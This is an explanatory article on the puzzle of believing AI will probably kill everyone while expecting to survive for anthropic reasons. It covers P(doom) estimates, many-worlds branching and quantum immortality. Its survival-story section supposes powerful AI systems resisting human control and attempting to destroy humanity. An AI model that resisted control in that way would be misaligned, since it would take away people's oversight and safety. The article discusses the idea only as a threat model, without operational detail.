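# Believing that AI will probably kill everyone and expecting to survive for anthropic reasons

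## The two beliefs and the apparent conflict

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence whose goals are compatible with human survival and control. In the rationalist community, a loose network of people who discuss reasoning, probability and AI on the website LessWrong and elsewhere, some think it is probably already too late for this effort to succeed. Some of these pessimists still expect to survive. Their reasoning is anthropic, meaning that it starts from the conditions under which anyone exists to observe anything. A dead person observes nothing, so any outcome a person goes on to observe will be one in which that person lived. "Anthropic survival" can serve as an umbrella term for expecting to survive on these grounds.

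In January 2025 a LessWrong user writing as Embee asked whether other people also felt that humanity had "probably messed up" alignment and would survive anyway "for weird anthropic reasons". Embee had wanted for weeks to find a place that examined the idea properly, and suspected that several people were inventing it independently. One commenter replied that nobody survives for anthropic reasons, and that anthropic reasons explain the situations in which someone happens to survive "by blind luck". Somebody answered that this felt deep but that they didn't get it. The commenter was distinguishing what keeps a person alive from what a survivor can conclude afterward.

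### What the pessimistic belief asserts

Alignment failure means building very capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival or control. Predicting it is a weaker claim than predicting that everyone will die. In *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They then identify four main "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive.

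AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because scientific barriers stop it (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). Or it might become powerful enough but not do so, because its goals give it no reason to (alignment), or because people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have such a reason (oversight). Systems that were indifferent to people and pursued mathematics instead would count as aligned in this sense, even if they were not morally exemplary.

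Each story faces its own problem. AI capabilities have kept rising, and the field keeps attracting money and talent. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but every party stands to gain by continuing development. Powerful systems will compete with people for scarce resources and may resist human control even if they bear no ill will. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks add up.

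From this the paper builds a P(doom), a person's probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Doom requires every story to fail, so one multiplies the chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed already:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

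The table gives the paper's worked examples. Each percentage under a story is the chance that the story holds if the stories to its left have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
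| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities turns modest disagreements about each story into an enormous disagreement about doom. The strong optimist rates each story nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and the pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times as high. The table also shows that doom requires more than alignment failing. For the pessimist, the chance that both plateaus and alignment all fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Oversight must fail too, which lowers the chance of doom to 66%. If the pessimist instead thought alignment was hopeless but gave oversight an even chance, their P(doom) would be much lower.

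The stories may not cover every way humanity could survive. In a commentary in the same journal, Dung describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile and beyond human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. An estimate of P(doom) that leaves out such stories is too high, so Dung treats the method as giving an upper bound. Adding up the known routes to destruction gives a lower bound. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Dung's point in principle but doubt that the error is large. They compare the method to guessing whether a friend will skip a party. One might list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list.

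It is hard to see how anthropic survival could be one of the missing stories. Cappelen and colleagues do consider a story of "incredible good luck", in which powerful AI systems try to destroy humanity and something goes wrong every time. But if each attempt has even odds of failing, the chance of surviving ten is about one in a thousand. Whatever the chance of such luck, P(doom) should account for it from the start. A person who says 90% has already left 10% for all the ways of surviving, including luck. The fact that nobody observes their own death does not stop an attack or disable a machine, so including it in the product as a further layer of protection would count the same luck twice.

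A person can also have a high P(doom) and expect to survive without any anthropic reasoning, because P(doom) usually covers more than death. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the term usually includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, and Cappelen and colleagues count a loss of autonomy as a failure to survive. Someone could therefore have a P(doom) of 95% and expect to live to ninety in a world that AI runs, where people no longer make any choice that matters. The puzzle arises only when doom means that everyone dies, including the person who expects to survive.

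### How far the estimates differ

Some people believe that AI will probably kill everyone. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls literally everyone dying "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

Most AI researchers give much lower numbers. AI Impacts, which has surveyed them since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the sample probably under-represents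 researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

A different panel gave even lower estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the institute's experts gave a 2% chance by 2050, and 5% by 2100, to AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population. This differs from doom because it includes disasters that most people would survive and excludes a bloodless loss of power. Even so, it should be more likely than the death of everyone, and the panel still gives it a far lower probability than Soares gives extinction.

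The reliability of these figures is disputed. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that they are vague intuitions presented as measurements, with no validated model or method behind them. That is a reasonable objection to basing laws on them, but it matters less here because the puzzle is whether one person's beliefs are consistent. Someone with a P(doom) of 90% may be badly wrong about AI and still need to explain why they expect to survive.

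### Branches, measure and an alarm clock

Arguments for anthropic survival often rely on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the view that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of the world. An ordinary morning can illustrate these ideas.

A heavy sleeper can't decide whether to get up for an early swim, and leaves the choice to a phone app that uses random numbers from a quantum device. The alarm has a one in ten chance of ringing at six, and otherwise will ring at eight. On the many-worlds interpretation, the world divides into branches, and the sleeper gets up at six in some of them and sleeps on in the others.

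The branches don't have equal weight. Quantum mechanics gives each outcome a number called its amplitude, and the outcome's weight is the squared size of that amplitude. The six o'clock alarm has an amplitude of about 0.316, so its weight is 0.316 squared, or about 0.1. This weight is the measure of the branches in which the alarm rings early, and it is used the way probability is used elsewhere. It would be a mistake to count one branch with a swim and one without and conclude that the odds are even.

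Suppose a friend telephones at six every time the sleeper tries this, to ask whether the alarm has gone off. The friend either hears yes or gets no answer, so after a month the friend has a perfect record of alarms at six. The record is worthless as a guide to how the app behaves. It reflects an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Likewise, whenever the sleeper is awake at six, they will find that the alarm has rung. That gives them no reason to have bet on it the night before, when the chance was one in ten. The alarm rang because of the random number, not because the sleeper was awake, which is the point of the "blind luck" reply to Embee.

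The comparison is imperfect because the sleeper who misses the swim wakes at eight and finds out, whereas a person killed by AI never finds out. People who expect anthropic survival think this difference changes what one should expect beforehand, and their critics disagree.

### Three meanings of "I will survive"

Much of the confusion comes from the ambiguity of "I will survive," which can be a claim about what the world contains, a claim about what any later observation must be like, or a forecast. Each meaning relates differently to a P(doom), the chance that AI kills everyone, of, say, 90%.

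**The existence claim is that some branch contains survivors.** Whether this fits with a high P(doom) depends on the reason for the 90% estimate. One pessimist may think the outcome depends on accidents that differ between branches, such as whether a war delays AI. On that view, branches with about a tenth of the total measure contain survivors, so the existence claim follows from the P(doom) itself. Another pessimist may be 90% sure that alignment is too hard. Its difficulty may be the same in every branch, as the digits of π are, so this person should think it quite likely that there are no surviving branches, or only freakish ones. Since both would give the same P(doom), a high number can be compatible with the existence claim but doesn't establish it alone. A very large universe with distant copies of the Earth would raise the same question without quantum branching.

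**The conditional claim: if I observe anything afterwards, I observe it as a survivor.** This is compatible with any P(doom) short of certainty, because it is close to a truism. In symbols,

P(I am alive | I observe something afterwards) = 1

holds whether the chance of being alive is 90%, 10% or one in a billion. It is the sleeper's discovery at six o'clock. The claim depends on the assumption that the dead observe nothing, and it leaves entirely open how likely it is that there will be any observing.

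**The expectation claim: I should now expect to survive, with a probability near 1.** Here the arithmetic looks fatal. If everyone dies then I die, so my chance of living can be no greater than the chance that not everyone dies:

P(I am alive) ≤ 1 − P(everyone dies) = 0.1

My probability of surviving can't be both near 1 and at most 0.1. The conditional claim "if I observe anything, I am alive" doesn't raise that upper limit. It implies "I shall almost certainly be alive" only if I add the premise that I shall almost certainly observe something, which contradicts a high P(doom).

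Defenders of anthropic survival answer that expectation concerns only experiences. They argue that because nobody can experience being dead, a person should expect only outcomes they survive, however small the measure of those outcomes. The best-known version of this argument is quantum immortality, the claim that a person should always expect to experience a branch in which they live on. If the defenders are right, "expect" in the expectation claim and "probability" in P(doom) refer to different things, and the two beliefs do not contradict each other.

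It would still leave an awkward question about money. A participant in Embee's thread proposed to settle the matter with a loan, in which the borrower receives a sum now and repays *r* times that sum some years later. A borrower who values money equally at either date, and who repays only if alive, should accept any *r* up to one divided by their chance of being alive. They should therefore agree to repay up to ten times the loan if their chance of survival is 10%, but hardly more than they borrowed if survival is nearly certain. A person who holds both beliefs has to choose between these limits. If they use the higher one, which is based on their P(doom), they concede that their expectation of survival doesn't guide at least this decision. If they use the lower one, which is based on that expectation, they will turn down loans that look generous given their own estimate of the risk.

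## Whether humanity survives in some branch

People can expect to live on in a surviving branch only if such a branch exists. In 2022, soon after the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published his essay "Death with Dignity", a LessWrong reader wrote a post connecting his pessimism with the many-worlds interpretation. The reader imagined physicists discovering that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, should have been making 1.2 planet-destroying black holes a month for years. The reader argued that if the calculation held up, our survival would show that many-worlds is true, because we could only be alive in some extremely improbable branch. By the same argument, if humanity is still here in fifty years, anyone who had been as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should become much more confident in many-worlds.

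Commenters doubted that such luck would be evidence for many-worlds in particular. One asked why it wouldn't equally suggest that the survivor was God's chosen protagonist. Even if the post is right that survival would be evidence for other branches, expecting to survive for anthropic reasons requires a separate argument that the existence of those branches is a reason to expect survival.

In the discussion below the post, one participant assumed that if many-worlds is correct, there will always be a future branch in which humanity continues. This person wasn't very worried about AI, but thought the idea would offer real hope to anyone who shared Yudkowsky's outlook. Somebody replied that many-worlds doesn't save us even if it is true. An experimenter could wire a bomb to a quantum device so that a person dies in one branch and lives in another, but in most situations people survive in both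 branches or die in both.

The participant thought this was silly. One quantum coin toss probably can't save a person who is certain to die under ordinary physics, but countless small differences between branches will accumulate before anyone creates an AI with general human abilities. Some branches will get a deadly AI, while in others the developers will happen to start from a harmless one, or researchers will find the right alignment method first.

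For this to work, quantum differences must grow until histories diverge, and the divergence must affect whether people live. There is good evidence that the differences grow, but much weaker evidence that they affect whether people survive.

### How small differences grow

All of this assumes that the branches exist. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026), the philosopher David Wallace argues that no known rival theory reproduces all confirmed quantum predictions, so anyone who accepts current physics should accept the branches too. Experiments in the coming decades will test some rivals in which large objects don't split. If one of these rivals is right, "some branch survives" just means "humanity survives", and a pessimist with a P(doom) of 90% should give it a 10% probability.

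If the branches are real, they diverge in ordinary life as well as in laboratories. Wallace's *Decoherence and Ontology* (2011) lists radiation that mutates a cell as one cause of branching, and chaos as another. Chaotic processes such as the weather magnify tiny differences exponentially, so different branches have different weather.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how fast the magnification works, using colliding balls. Quantum mechanics leaves a slight blur in where one ball will strike another. If the blur is Δb before the first collision, then after *n* collisions it has grown to

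Δb × (1 + 2*l*/*r*)ⁿ

where *r* is the radius of a ball and *l* is the distance it travels between collisions. On a billiard table the blur starts at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a small fraction of the width of a proton, and each collision multiplies it by about 70. After eight collisions it is as large as the ball's radius, and there is real quantum uncertainty about which ball takes part in the next collision. Bumper cars need about 25 collisions. For molecules of air the blur is larger than the molecule from the start.

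Albrecht and Phillips extend the argument to a coin toss. Random jostling of molecules makes the timing of a nerve signal uncertain by about a thousandth of a second. In their example, that changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, which is enough to make heads or tails a quantum event. They leave out many complications and offer this only as a plausibility argument.

Larger systems may be just as sensitive. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) found that in a model of turbulence, the random motion of molecules alone disturbed the largest swirls within a few turnover times, roughly the time a swirl takes to go round. They have not yet confirmed this for the full equations of fluid flow. If it holds for those equations, and if Albrecht and Phillips are right that the molecular motion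 is itself quantum, then storms will soon differ between branches that separate today.

Differences between branches, such as different storms, can affect whether an AI is aligned only if they change what people do. AI Impacts observes that brains can be chaotic, although not everything they do is, and that quantum uncertainty would matter for behaviour if chaos amplified it at every scale, but whether it does is unsettled. A participant in a 2022 discussion on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, guessed that other people could notice the effects of such noise on a person within weeks, and that it would alter some crucial decisions within years. Another suggestion was that molecular noise affects how parents' DNA recombines, so that different branches produce different children and, over centuries at most, different societies. That is too slow if AI arrives in ten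 years, because those children would all be under ten.

A deeper objection is that large differences in history can leave the outcome unchanged. The same discussion compared some extinction risks to attractors, states towards which a system tends from many starting points. Disturbing a few molecules centuries before the industrial revolution would probably not have prevented it. London can have different weather in every branch and still be warmer in July than in January in nearly all of them. If competition between AI companies pushes just as steadily towards disaster, branches in which different people run those companies may still end the same way.

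### Facts that every branch shares

A fact is fixed if it is the same in every branch, as the difficulty of alignment may be, and branch-dependent if it varies, as when a war delays AI in only some branches. A LessWrong exchange about the site's "informal" talk of many worlds centered on this distinction.

One participant objected to people treating every possible future as a branch. The participant thought it entirely possible, and was tempted to say probable, that AI research would kill everyone in every branch descending from the present. For example, if a programmer makes a mistake in a ten-minute calculation whose correct answer is 63, the computer may return 62, and it will do so in practically all the branches that form while the program runs, because the error was there at the start. The person waiting for the answer is uncertain only because they haven't found the error. Similarly,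 a process already under way may be certain to kill us, or certain to save us, even if we aren't clever enough to tell which.

Somebody else had claimed that a 99% chance of annihilation guarantees survivors in 1% of worlds. The objector thought this was the mistake. Everyone might die in every branch, humanity might survive in all of them, or the outcome might depend on the branch. A P(doom) of 99% combines these possibilities, so it doesn't determine how likely each one is.

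The opponent answered that "in no branch at all" is an extremely hard condition to meet. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a given piece of computer memory with probability 10⁻¹², and a calculation fails only if 200 such pieces flip together. The probability of failure is then 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. A civilisation performing 10²² operations a second would wait about 10²³⁷⁰ years to see a failure, but branches where one happens still exist. The Earth is far less orderly than a computer protected against errors, so quantum noise has many more ways to affect its future.

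This opponent did not think quantum luck was our main hope. They wrote that uncertainty about how AI works outweighs quantum uncertainty about the outcome, but that it is overwhelmingly likely that humanity survives in some branches. The objector eventually conceded that doom in every branch was a poor example. Taken literally, the claim that humanity survives in some branch probably follows from many-worlds, since Wallace thinks that essentially every physically possible outcome occurs in some branch.

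This establishes less than it seems to, because the opponent left open whether humanity survives through something like fluctuations in the weather or something like a freakish run of cosmic-ray accidents. Branches of the first kind could have substantial measure, but those of the second might have a measure like the 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰ in the computer example. A branch with so little measure may not even count as a world, since on Wallace's account branches are approximate patterns in the quantum state, and the approximation must fail at some point.

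The computer example also fits some stages of AI development better than others. Nobody has engineered the race to build AI so that noise can't affect it, and different branches could well contain different laboratories, laws and research ideas. But a very capable AI trying to kill people would notice and correct errors, much as competent engineers do. If quantum differences save humanity in many branches, they will probably do so before such an AI exists.

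### At least one survivor, and how many

Numbers make the disagreement easier to see, but counting branches takes some care. Wallace denies that there is any fact about how many branches exist, because one description may have 100 where a finer one has 10,000. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) defends a rule that counts branches of equal amplitude, which makes ratios between branch numbers meaningful. "A thousand branches" can then mean the future divided into a thousand parts of equal measure.

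Suppose that each of these has a 1% chance of containing survivors, and that learning the fate of one would tell us nothing about the others. The chance that all thousand fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times, so

P(at least one branch survives) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance of a fixed fact that dooms every branch, such as that no alignment method people could find in time would work. The probability that at least one branch survives then cannot exceed 10%, however many branches there are. If each branch has a 10% chance of surviving when that fact does not hold, each branch's overall chance of survival is still 1%. At least one branch will almost certainly survive if the fact does not hold, so the total probability that at least one survives is 10% to more than forty decimal places.

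| What decides the outcome | P(doom) | Chance that at least one branch survives | Average share of measure that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate luck in each of 1,000 branches | 99% | 99.996% | 1% |
| A 90% chance of shared doom, otherwise separate luck in 1,000 branches | 99% | 10% | 1% |
| One fixed fact that saves or dooms all branches | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Separate luck, with odds of one in a million in each of a billion branches | 99.9999% | almost 100% | 0.0001% |

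The top three rows all have a P(doom) of 99%, but the chance that anyone survives anywhere ranges from 1% to near certainty. A pessimist who says "99%, but some branch will make it" therefore has to explain what the 99% consists of.

The 10% limit doesn't apply to the claim that humanity survives in some branch if extremely unlikely branches count. Whatever the facts about alignment, cosmic rays could still wreck a hostile AI's computers in some branch. But such branches have so little measure that including them barely changes the average share of branches in which humanity survives.

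The bottom row shows why knowing that some branch survives doesn't tell us how large a share survives. With a billion branches and a one-in-a-million chance of survival in each, about a thousand should survive, and it is almost certain that at least one would. Together, the survivors would make up a millionth of the whole. With more branches and worse odds, the surviving share could be arbitrarily close to zero while at least one branch was still almost certain to survive. LessWrong users debating whether other branches might rescue ours have considered a surviving measure as small as 2⁻⁷⁵.

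The objector in the LessWrong exchange thought there was a decent chance that people very like us would survive for many millennia in branches that split from ours centuries ago. The objector wrote that they are people too, but that their survival did little to lessen the sadness of everyone here being killed.

### Splitting the timeline on purpose

If survival in some branch is valuable in itself, people could try to make it more likely. *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (2022), a post on the blog Measure is unceasing, cross-posted to the EA Forum, proposed tying important decisions to quantum random numbers. The decision has to be large enough that the branches face partly separate risks. Choosing the colour of a house this way would achieve nothing, because the same AI would arrive either way.

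A commenter's toy example shows how a quantum coin could raise the chance that some branch survives, even when the danger depends on fixed facts. Humanity must choose between two very large numbers, A and B, and will be destroyed if the one it chooses is the product of exactly two primes. Nobody knows whether either number is. If everyone chooses A, all branches share one fate. If a quantum coin decides, half the measure depends on A and half on B, so humanity dies out in every branch only if both numbers are fatal. With even odds for each number, the chance that some branch survives rises from 50% to 75%, the same improvement the blog post used as its illustration.

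On average, 50% of the measure still survives. The post acknowledged that a person inside a branch is no safer. The method also doesn't help if every available choice is fatal, for example if both A and B had the deadly property.

The post suggested that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, could have let a quantum die decide whether to invest in OpenAI. It also suggested that the website random.org could switch to quantum numbers, which would affect many small decisions, or that someone could supply quantum randomness to cryptocurrency contracts. A rationality camp for students had already used quantum randomness to admit some applicants in about 2019. The main drawback is that people often know which option is best, and randomising makes them choose a worse one in some branches.

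The most damaging objection seems to have been that there are already far too many branches for a deliberate split to matter much. A split changes the number of surviving branches by at most a factor of two, but that number is uncertain over an immense range. It would therefore be an astonishing coincidence if the split made the difference between humanity surviving in no branch and surviving in at least one. Measure is unceasing later carried a note at the top of the post quoting this objection, with the comment that the author was "no longer as excited".

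The author answered that having many branches doesn't help if nearly all of them are alike. A world that quantum luck saved without human help might have to be very strange. For example, the first researchers to discover how to build a dangerous AI might keep dying of aneurysms until governments noticed and banned the work. But a commenter pointed out that survival doesn't require anything so odd. If people are unsure enough about a decision to consider splitting the timeline over it, there will be fairly normal branches in which they decide each way. Deliberate randomising therefore adds little. It has the least downside when two options look equally good, but stray noise is most likely to have split those decisions already.

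Why would anyone want more variety between branches if the total measure of survival stays the same? The author compared this to a runaway trolley threatening one's whole family. Saving as many relatives as possible matters most, but one might separately care a little that at least one of them lives. Another contributor quoted an argument against valuing branches without regard to their weight. If each new branch counted in full, the best way to do good would be to sit in a basement all day measuring the spins of atoms, which would create worlds without affecting anyone's life. Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes* grants that a quantum random-number generator can ensure that someone in some branch makes the best choice. It still advises that many-worlds should leave our decisions largely unchanged, because life in each branch goes on as it would in a single world with random events.

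Another example from the EA Forum discussion shows a drawback of making different choices in different branches. Suppose a government can either speed up AI research or hold it back. It knows that one option carries a 98% risk of catastrophe and the other none, but it doesn't know which. If it tosses a coin that lands the same way in every branch, and all branches then share one fate, the risk is 49%. A quantum coin leaves the average risk at 49% and guarantees that half the measure survives, but it raises from 49% to 98% the chance that at least 40% of the measure meets with catastrophe. The government may not need special equipment for this, because if Albrecht and Phillips are right, an ordinary coin is already a quantum coin.

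## Whether a person should expect to experience survival

Even if humanity survives in some branch, a person needs a further reason to expect to find themselves there. The usual reason comes from a thought experiment that the physicist Euan Squires published in 1986 and Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, made famous. Hugh Everett, who invented the many-worlds interpretation, may have had the idea earlier. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, writes that Everett believed in quantum immortality possibly as early as 1957 but didn't publicise it. Everett's biographers disagree about whether he believed in it.

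### The argument from many worlds

Suppose a quantum event with even odds decides whether a person dies instantly or escapes unharmed. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Both outcomes occur. Half the measure contains a living person and half a dead one.
2. The dead observe nothing.
3. The survivor remembers everything up to the event, and so continues the original person's life as much as anyone continues their own from one day to the next.
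4. The survivor's experience is therefore the only experience that follows the original person's.
5. So the person should expect, with certainty, to survive.

If the event recurs, the argument implies the same certainty of experiencing survival before each round, even though the surviving branch has a measure of 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds. If there is only one world, the person should expect to last a round or two and then experience nothing. Tegmark could think of no other feasible experiment that would distinguish many-worlds from the traditional view that only one outcome happens. Only the person at risk could see this experiment's result.

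Someone who accepts many-worlds can accept the first four steps fairly easily, because they are claims about what happens. The fifth is about what a person should expect, and most of the disagreement is over whether it follows from the other four.

None of this is a reason to take risks with one's life. Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, takes quantum immortality more seriously than most writers, and opens with a warning that the idea is one of the strongest arguments against suicide. If it is true, an attempt will probably leave the person alive but seriously injured and suffering, and if it is false, it offers no protection. Turchin urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help.

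In a 2001 lecture, the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that if the argument works, people should expect to survive illness and traffic accidents too, because every cause of death ultimately depends on quantum events. The same would apply to AI. Lewis rejected many-worlds, mainly because he thought it couldn't make sense of probability. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) argues that the interpretation cannot account for the Born rule, which turns squared amplitudes into the probabilities that physicists test. If that is right, the argument's first step is doubtful, but another version of the argument doesn't need branches.

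### Copies in a very large universe

Tegmark (2009), in *Many Worlds in Context*, found that the most controversial issues about many-worlds also arise outside quantum mechanics. Immortality seems to be one of these issues. If space is large and varied enough, the same arrangements of matter will recur, including those that make up people. Turchin cites estimates that the nearest exact copy of you is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away, and that a person's conscious memories amount to about 2.5 gigabytes. That much memory allows for an enormous but finite number of different minds, roughly a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, so a large enough universe can repeat them.

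Some of those copies will share a person's whole history up to the moment of death and then live on. Turchin defines immortality in terms of moments of experience, where O(I, t) is the experience that a person I has at time t. The person is immortal if, for every O(I, t), there is at least one O(I, t+1) somewhere, so no moment of experience is the last.

Expecting to survive for anthropic reasons makes sense only if two conditions hold. The first, a factual one, is that the universe is so vast that whenever an observer dies, a copy of that observer lives through the same moment. The universe must also be varied enough to contain an escape from every danger. Turchin gives the example of a pilot whose spacecraft is falling into the Sun. In a sufficiently varied universe, aliens rescue some copy of the pilot, or a copy wakes up and finds it was a dream.

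The other condition is that a person has to regard the survival of a copy as their own survival. Turchin compares this to a machine that scans a traveller, destroys the original and builds a duplicate on Mars. Anyone willing to travel that way should also take comfort in distant copies. The only difference is that nobody needs to send the information, because the copy is already there. Someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken causal connection can't take comfort in distant copies, but might still accept quantum immortality, because a future branch develops from the present.

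Turchin finds that some form of immortality holds in two-thirds of the combinations of universe and identity he considers, and suggests a credence of about 50%. He admits that the numbers are arbitrary, and they are, because the number of combinations doesn't show how likely each one is.

Yudkowsky may mean the large-universe version when he writes about "anthropic immortality". Embee's post linked to several of his remarks on Twitter, some from 2019, and called them "somewhat cryptic". In one, Yudkowsky wrote that the conclusion doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, because "a large classical universe gives you the same result". That makes quantum immortality seem like one case of a more general idea. But he also called anthropic immortality "a whole different dubious kettle of worms", which suggests that he considers it a separate and shakier claim. One participant in the thread wondered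 whether the doubtful part was the lack of continuity, since a person might "survive" as a copy in a completely different part of the universe, but doubted that this would bother Yudkowsky. Nobody in the thread settled what he meant, so it would be unwise to cite him as a believer.

### Whether an AI catastrophe would qualify

After popular articles about the thought experiment brought him many letters, Tegmark posted a cautionary note on his website. In the note, quoted in *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (Bruce, 2004), he gives three conditions that a case must meet for the argument to apply.

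The outcome must depend on a quantum event, so that the person enters a combination of living and dead states. Bruce thinks almost any fair source of random numbers will do, even a tumbling drum of lottery balls. An AI catastrophe meets this condition only to the extent that it depends on facts that differ between branches. Miller and Turchin write in *Quantum Immortality* that a person who survives AI doom will do so either through unlikely luck or because P(doom) is small, and only the luck could depend on a quantum event.

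The person must also die, or at least lose consciousness, before they can become aware of the outcome. A slow or visible takeover does not meet this condition, because people who spend months watching an AI take control of governments and power stations know which kind of branch they are in. A sudden worldwide attack seems more likely to meet it, but may not, because the condition depends on how long ago the branches separated.

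Suppose that a research decision this year leads to safe AI in branches with 10% of the measure. In the other 90%, an AI kills everyone without warning five years from now. During those five years, people can't tell from anything they see which set of branches they are in, so they should assign a 10% probability to being in a safe one. Only people in safe branches will be alive in six years, but that doesn't raise the probability for anyone now.

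The philosopher Charles Sebens makes the same point about much shorter delays. Once the branches have separated, there are several copies of the person, and each can ask how likely they are to be the one that lives. Rationality surely doesn't require them all to be as optimistic as possible. Sebens thinks this holds even if the delay is too short for the copies to think, because a survivor can look back and ask what the right odds would have been. Bruce says he would be terrified if the result had been decided but he didn't know it yet.

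Someone who believes in quantum immortality can reply that even in the last second before the attack, it fails in some further branches. But by then the pessimist's 10% no longer helps the people in doomed branches, who would have to rely on freak accidents, like the run of cosmic rays that wrecks a protected computer.

Tegmark's remaining condition is that the event must be virtually certain to kill the person, not merely injure them. Suppose an AI kills someone in 98% of the measure, leaves them maimed or captive in 1.9%, and never attacks in 0.1%. The person is then maimed or captive in 95% of the measure where they are alive, so they should expect one of those outcomes even if they ignore every branch in which they die.

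Tegmark thought most accidents and common causes of death clearly fail at least one of the conditions. He was also confident that he could die gradually even if he couldn't die all at once, since he could enter a branch in which his memory and speed of thought were fading. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre has pointed out that if losing consciousness were all-or-nothing, the same reasoning would imply that people never fall asleep, because there would always be some branch in which they stayed awake.

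One person's survival may also be weak evidence that everyone else survives. In Turchin's example of a submerged submarine, a hull collapse kills the whole crew, so a sailor who is still alive will almost always find the submarine intact. But when a catastrophe kills people separately, one person can survive it alone. Turchin calls this kind of immortality a "Plan D" for global risks, after preventing them, building refuges and leaving traces of humanity for others to find.

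### The branches where the person dies

Many supporters of many-worlds reject the fifth step even when all of Tegmark's conditions hold. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien, 2025), which the philosophy journal *Synthese* has accepted, replies to three of them: the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace.

Carroll objects that all of a person's future branches are equally real, including those in which the person dies. Many people dread sudden oblivion in itself, and it is as much a part of their future as survival is. A gain in one branch also doesn't make up for a loss in another. Someone who loses a dollar on an even bet gets no comfort from the version of them who won a million, because the two are now different people. In the same way, those who die gain nothing from the versions of them that survive.

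The LessWrong post *Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell* similarly argues that the person making the decision is the one who exists now, who is entitled not to want to die, whatever some future survivor thinks. The post gives the example of a pill that causes violent diarrhoea and also convinces whoever takes it that taking it was a good idea. Everyone who had taken the pill would recommend it, but taking it would still be a mistake.

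Papineau thinks the argument for immortality gets its certainty from the wrong time. Suppose that branches with 10% of the measure contain a living person. Afterwards, the survivor can discard the other 90% and work out the chance of being alive as

0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1

That is correct after the event, but beforehand the person should not divide by 0.1, because nothing has yet ruled out the other branches. Papineau calls this error "premature renormalisation", and says that people should expect a branch in which they die as much as they expect any other branch of the same measure.

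Wallace objects that if people should never expect death because they can't experience it, the same should be true in a single world, and nobody should ever have expected to die. He doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive, because death is philosophically complicated. He also argues that anyone who prefers certain life to certain death should prefer living in branches with a large measure and dying in those with a small measure, rather than the reverse.

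### Two meanings of "What should I expect?"

O'Brien replies that Papineau has assumed what he needs to show. On many-worlds every outcome happens, so before the event there are only measures, and the dispute is about how those measures should guide expectation. The answer to Wallace is that many-worlds makes a difference, because death in a single world ends a person's experience, whereas if there are branches, the experience continues in one of them without splitting.

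O'Brien thinks people talk past each other because "What should I expect?" can mean two things. If it means "What should I expect to happen?", everyone should use the ordinary probabilities, including for their own death. If it means "In which futures should I expect to find myself?", O'Brien treats it as a conditional question: given that I will have successors somewhere, what will they experience? Branches without successors are irrelevant to that question, just as a person wondering what kind of home they could give a child does not need to consider where they would live if they never had a child.

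This removes the contradiction between a P(doom) of 90% and an expectation of survival, but it weakens the expectation so much that it is very close to the truism that if I observe anything afterwards, I will be alive. O'Brien would answer that on many-worlds the condition is sure to hold, because there will be a successor in some branch. But on many-worlds, a couple with a 10% chance of conceiving will also have a child in some branch, and it would still be rash for them to start preparing for a baby.

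The defender of immortality can reply that the couple will also exist in the childless branches and be disappointed there, whereas nobody is left to be disappointed in a branch where the person has died. This difference is real, but it matters only if a person should expect only what they will be there to experience, an assumption Carroll and Papineau reject. The physicist David Deutsch, who supports many-worlds, has said that ignoring the histories in which one is absent is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from quantum theory, and he guesses that it is false.

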